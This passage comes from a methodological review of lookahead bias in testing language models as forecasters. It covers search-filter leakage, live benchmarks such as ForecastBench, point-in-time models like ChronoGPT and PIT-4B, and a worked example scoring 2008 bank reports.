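One model, TinyLlama, still seemed to show real detection, with a result of 0.93. If that came from memory, it should have been clearest for dates just before and just after the model's cutoff, which differ in little else. But for dates within three months of the cutoff, the result was 0.38, worse than guessing. A slow drift over the years in how the model scored the prompts explains this better than memorisation does.

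These models are small, and some of the failure may come from the labels, because a date within a model's training period does not guarantee that the training data covered that company on that day. Still, the failure is consistent with earlier work. Roy and colleagues cite a study by Duan and colleagues that found membership inference close to chance on pre-training data, and in the Hubble experiments a text inserted only once was barely distinguishable from one left out. Even a perfect membership test would not show whether a forecast was clean, because the model could have learned the outcome from other articles.

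## Using models whose training really ends before the test

If a model's training ended before an outcome happened, researchers don't need to estimate how much the model memorised about that outcome. They can either test an existing model only on events after its training ended, or train a model only on text from before the test period.

### Testing on later events

The newest models, which people most want to know about, have the fewest later events to test them on. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, so by early December only three months of usable events had passed. Testing its forecasts a year ahead means waiting until September 2027, when most users will probably have moved to a newer model.

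Three months also provide little evidence. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is roughly

1/√(number of years),

which is 2 for a quarter of a year. A trading agent with no skill would therefore show a ratio above 2 about one time in six. Forecasting questions have a similar problem because many of them can depend on one event. If a model simply assumed the right winner of a US presidential election, for example, it could do well on many questions about the following year. Paleka and colleagues recommend using several test periods with different as-of dates, but a new model doesn't have enough history for that.

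The test should start at the model's release date, since the weights normally stay fixed after that. A stated training cutoff is less safe. Paleka and colleagues point out that it may cover only pre-training, while the developer keeps collecting users' preferences for post-training, and some developers state no cutoff. Starting at the release date also excludes a shorter period than it used to, because developers now release models sooner after the cutoff.

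The release date only limits what one set of weights can contain. Later information can still affect the model's answers if the provider puts a new model behind the same product name or, as Anthropic reportedly did, adds recent facts to the system message (hidden text placed before each conversation). A researcher can largely avoid both problems by requesting a fixed version through the API and writing the system message herself.

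The choice of questions can also reveal answers. Suppose a researcher in 2025 collects questions from 2021 that already have an answer, including whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could be known in 2025 only if it was "no". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test and 10% in another had this flaw. Researchers can avoid it by using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

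### Search results from after the as-of date

Many forecasting systems search the web before they answer. In a live test this is harmless, because no page contains the outcome yet. In a backtest, researchers usually tell the search engine to return only pages from before the as-of date.

In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested how well search-engine date filters keep out later information. For each of 393 Metaculus questions with known outcomes, they collected about 100 pages through Google, limited to dates before the question opened. They did the same with DuckDuckGo for 389 of the questions. A language model then rated how much each page revealed from after the question opened.

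| Questions with at least one page that | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| gave strong evidence of the answer or revealed it | 71% | 81% |
| revealed the answer | 41% | 55% |

One question, from November 2021, was whether another country would join NATO before 2024. The search returned a page marked as last updated in 2020 that mentioned Finland joining in 2023. For a question about North Korean missiles, it returned a 2016 article with a sidebar about a launch in December 2023. Even a page that doesn't mention an event can give away the answer. One timeline of US-Iran conflict ran to 2025 and listed no war, which made it fairly clear that there had been none by 2024.

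El Lahib and colleagues then measured how leaking pages affected forecasts, using 93 questions from after gpt-oss-120b's cutoff for which the search had found a page revealing the answer. The model's average Brier score was 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with pages free of later information, and 0.108 with pages that gave strong evidence or revealed the answer. The effect may be smaller in practice, because the researchers gave the model only the leaking pages, about five per question, while a real system would find them among many harmless ones.

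A search engine that has learned from later searches can influence a backtest even if every page with later information is removed, because its ranking affects which old pages the model reads. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently. The institute existed then, but few people searching for a large Chinese city would have been looking for it.

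Brini (2026), in *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls*, measured this effect in encoders, which turn questions and passages into embeddings so that a search system can find the passages closest to a question. Brini trained a series of encoders on earnings calls, with yearly cutoffs from 2010 to 2024. When each encoder continued the training of the previous one, later encoders found executives' answers in old calls better than the encoder available at the time had. Extra training on calls already in the encoder's training data brought no such gain, so the later text was responsible. A point-in-time language model also answered better from passages that later encoders retrieved, although its own weights contained nothing from the future.

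Encoders trained from scratch on a fixed amount of text did not gain overall from later text, and the later encoders forecast share returns no better. This kind of leakage is therefore probably a minor problem for a study of returns, but a more serious one for a system that answers questions from old documents.

El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching only frozen snapshots, which are copies of web pages saved at the time, though they did not test this. Snapshots solve the problem of updated pages but not of ranking. For example, a system from the company FutureSearch returns only saved pages but still ranks them with today's Google. Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking pages with an old embedding model or by simple word matching, though this would probably find fewer useful pages.

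### Live forecasting benchmarks in 2026

A live benchmark collects forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. The best known is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases of share prices, armed conflicts and economic figures.

The results have changed quickly. Earlier in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, 0.017 Brier points ahead of the best models. It projected that models would catch up in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable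 from superforecasters. The best system came from the company Cassi AI.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their forecasts in a single exercise in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) adds that a system could score well on ForecastBench's prediction-market questions by copying the current market price, which the benchmark provides and which is already a good forecast. Of the 527 forecasters tested by August, 442 did worse than that price. None clearly beat it after Dominus allowed for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close.

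Metaculus compares people and automated forecasters on the same questions. *FutureEval Spring Results* covers 173 automated forecasters and 297 questions about events between January and May 2026. Ten professional forecasters, who answered 99 of the questions, still beat the automated ones.

These disagreements are about how to compare models with people, and memorised outcomes are not a concern. By contrast, *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review from August, casts doubt on several other claims that models match superforecasters, because those claims rest on backtests. But live scores often come from systems that combine several models with search tools, so they may not show how well any single model forecasts. A live benchmark also cannot test how a model would have judged events in 2008.

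### Building a model from dated text

For a period that far back, a researcher needs a point-in-time model. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) describe ChronoGPT, a series of models with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained the first model on 7 billion tokens of text from before 2000, going through it about ten times because there was so little of it. They then continued the training on 65 billion tokens of later text in date order, and saved a version, or vintage, for each year up to 2024.

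Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models from scratch for *DATEDGPT*, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens. The researchers sorted web pages by the date on which a crawler copied them. A page copied in 2015 may date from the 1990s, but it can't contain anything written after 2015. The crawl date is therefore a safe upper bound on the age of the text, as a model's release date is for its training data.

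In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model, PIT-4B, with 4 billion parameters. They trained it once on a trillion tokens of web text in date order, and saved a version when the text reached the end of each year from 2013 to 2024.

Post-training is harder to limit to a cutoff date, because most examples of good answers come from recent writers or recent models. The ChronoGPT team had GPT-4.1 check each example for anything that was unknown or unimportant before 2000. They kept only the roughly 425,000 examples that GPT-4.1 cleared with the highest possible confidence, and used them for every vintage of the model.

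Yan and colleagues created new examples for each year. A current model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, turned that year's documents into questions and answers, and a script rejected any that contained words not in the source document, apart from connecting words such as "and". This is the strictest of the three methods. Current models chose both the documents and the questions, so some hindsight could still enter that way.

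Kelly and colleagues had GPT-5-nano remove examples containing facts that could become outdated, but it should have removed those containing facts from after the model's cutoff date. They told it to keep the statement that React 18, a version of a programming tool, introduced a certain feature, because that fact will not change. But React 18 came out in 2022, so the statement would teach a model with a 2013 cutoff something from nine years later. This would hardly affect a study of share prices, but the fine-tuned models are not strictly free of later information.

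The ChronoGPT team checked for leakage by having each vintage complete sentences about major events, such as the Enron scandal and the COVID-19 pandemic. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* reports 76 correct answers out of 80 for events within the models' training periods, and none out of 76 for later events. This is good evidence against large-scale leakage, but the test would not reveal a few later documents about a small company in the training data.

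### Measuring the value of hindsight

With several vintages, a researcher can compare a model that trained on the outcome period with a similar model that didn't. Yan and colleagues did this with 61,290 sets of company headlines from 2014 to 2024. The previous year's model gave each one a rating F, which was 1 for good news, 0 for neutral and −1 for bad. The latest model, trained on text up to 2024, gave it a rating L. They then fitted

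next day's return = β₁F + β₂(L − F) + other terms.

A positive β₂ is supposed to measure the "lookahead premium", the extra predictive power a model gains from training on later text. For the fine-tuned DatedGPT models, β₂ was a highly significant 26.4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per standard deviation of L − F. It was 40.1 basis points for PIT-4B and was not significant for ChronoGPT.

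However, the first two terms can also be written as

(β₁ − β₂)F + β₂L,

so β₂ is simply the weight on the latest model's rating when both ratings are available. Suppose two analysts read the same headline, neither knows the future, and they make different mistakes. Averaging their ratings would predict returns better than either rating alone, so both would get a positive weight. A positive β₂ therefore doesn't show that the latest model used hindsight.

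Comparing the two ratings separately is more informative. A one-standard-deviation increase in the rating was associated with returns 28.3 basis points higher for the previous year's DatedGPT model and 33.0 higher for the latest one. The latest model's advantage was therefore 4.7 basis points, not 26.4. For PIT-4B, the advantage was 3.1 basis points. Some of this advantage may come from better language skills, since the later DatedGPT models also did slightly better on general tests. Yan and colleagues could check this by training two models on the same earlier text from different random starting weights and measuring β₂ for that pair.

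Training on later text seems to matter even less when researchers use embeddings and a separate regression to predict returns. He and colleagues found that portfolios based on ChronoGPT did about as well as those based on a much larger Llama model, and Kelly and colleagues found little difference between their dated models and the final one. This fits Brini's result for returns. Kelly and colleagues suggest that later text may change a model's embeddings without making them more useful for predicting returns.

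### What the date limit costs

Kelly and colleagues ask how much performance one must sacrifice to eliminate lookahead bias, and answer "very little". Their own results don't support this. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the 2024 version of PIT-4B and three ordinary models:

| Test | PIT-4B | Gemma-3-4B | LLaMA-7B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday physical reasoning | 78.9 | 80.0 | 79.7 | 74.8 |
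| Yes-or-no questions | 63.0 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 66.4 |
| Easier school science | 54.4 | 81.8 | 72.1 | 72.2 |
| Average of all seven tests | 58.1 | 69.2 | 66.1 | 58.5 |

PIT-4B nearly matches the larger models on physical reasoning, but its average is 11.1 points below Gemma-3-4B's and 8.0 below LLaMA-7B's. Guessing would average about 36, so PIT-4B's margin over guessing is about a third smaller than Gemma-3-4B's and a quarter smaller than LLaMA-7B's. Gemma-3-1B averages slightly higher than PIT-4B with about a quarter as many parameters. Kelly and colleagues concede in their limitations that a gap remains on tasks that require more reasoning.

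The date limit can't be the main reason for this gap, because text up to the end of 2024 includes nearly everything that was available to train the other models. The gap probably comes from the amount and quality of the training, as Kelly and colleagues argue. The comparison therefore hardly tests how much a date limit weakens a model. A backtest on 2014 data would need the 2013 version, which was trained on much less of the trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, the 2013–2020 versions scored 2.5 to 4.4 points lower on following instructions than the 2021–2024 versions.

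### Later text in a model from 1930

Talkie is a much larger point-in-time model, with 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" on recent web pages, using the same design and amount of computation. Talkie did worse than the twin on standard tests, but leaving out questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the difference.

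Some of the remaining difference probably comes from poor scans of old books. In the team's experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human ones. Newer transcription software makes fewer mistakes, but it sometimes inserts modern facts into the old text.

The team filtered out documents with anachronistic phrases, but some later text still got through. When asked who was US president in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed several of his New Deal laws. Its answers also include some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later text can get past a filter because libraries sometimes record the wrong date for a book and publishers add material to later editions. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930* gives the example of a 1925 book with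 a preface added in 1960. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) found that later volumes of periodicals founded before 1913 could pass its date filter.

Yet when someone asked talkie whether there would be a second world war, its answer was no, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". Anyone who saw only this answer would think that the model had no information about events after 1930.

Post-training can also make a model less authentic to its period without adding later facts. Levine and colleagues took their first examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers. After this training, an earlier version with 7 billion parameters answered in the style of modern web lists.

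### Whether a small model can stand in for a large one

A researcher can't find out how well GPT-6 Astra forecasts by testing a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The ChronoGPT and DatedGPT papers acknowledge this and offer their models as clean benchmarks. In a simulation of trading on news headlines from 2007 to 2023, ChronoGPT had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters had 1.53, and a Llama model with 3 billion had 1.76. The ChronoGPT paper concludes that at least 54% of the Llama model's predictive success (0.95/1.76) does not depend on leakage. It calls this minimum conservative because ChronoGPT trained on much less text and should understand headlines less well.

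This is a reasonable estimate but not a true minimum. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters had a Sharpe ratio of only 0.38, although it had probably trained on far more text than ChronoGPT. More training text therefore doesn't guarantee better trading. Each ratio also has a standard error of about 0.25 over the 16.5 years.

A model trained only on text from before the test period is most useful for showing that a relationship exists. If news tone measured with such a model predicts returns, the relationship can be found without hindsight, regardless of what larger models have memorised. If the test shows no relationship, the model may be too weak to detect one. The amount of hindsight in a small model also doesn't show how much there is in a large one, because larger models memorise more from the same text.

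### An example: the tone of bank reports in 2008

Suppose a researcher wants to score the tone of reports that US banks published in 2008, to see whether banks with gloomier reports were more likely to fail afterwards.

A leading current model would understand the banks' reports best, but it has also trained on years of writing about which banks failed and why. Telling it to ignore everything after a cutoff date would not let the researcher claim more, because she couldn't check whether the instruction had worked. Hiding the banks' names wouldn't either, because the text would still show that a lender was writing during a credit crisis. She could test the model on bank reports published after its release, but this would only measure how well it judges tone in today's reports.

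DatedGPT and PIT-4B start in 2013, five years too late, but ChronoGPT goes back to 1999. She should use the 2007 vintage for every report published in 2008. The 2008 vintage could have trained on news of Lehman Brothers' collapse in September, which would contaminate its score for a report from February. When completing a sentence about the world economy in 2008, the 2007 vintage continued with "market" and the 2008 vintage with "crisis". For annual reports about 2008, which banks published in early 2009, she should use the 2008 vintage.

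ChronoGPT can process only 1,792 tokens (roughly 1,300 words) at a time, so she would have to score each report in short passages and average the results. She would also need to check that it works on bank reports, because its developers tested it on headlines. The people who check its scores will know about the crisis too, so they should judge passages from a calmer year, such as 2003.

She could also count gloomy words. This is crude, but it is free of hindsight if she uses a word list compiled before 2008. A later list might include words chosen because they mattered in the crisis.

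| Method | What she could claim |
|---|---|
| Current model, with or without a cutoff instruction | How the reports read to someone who may know what happened next |
| Current model with names hidden | The same, unless she can show that no other clues remain |
| Current model tested on reports from after its release | How well it judges tone today, but nothing about hindsight in its 2008 scores |
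| Word count with a list from before 2008 | Whether banks that used more gloomy words failed more often |
| ChronoGPT's 2007 vintage | If it finds a relationship, that one could find it without hindsight |

For a claim about warning signs, her main result should come from the 2007 vintage, with the word count as a check. She can also report the current model's scores, but a stronger relationship there could come from better reading or from hindsight. If only the current model's scores show a relationship, she could run ChronoGPT's 2024 vintage on the same reports. If its scores show the relationship too, hindsight becomes a more likely explanation, because the 2007 and 2024 vintages have the same design and size. Hindsight would still not be certain, since the 2024 vintage has also had more training.
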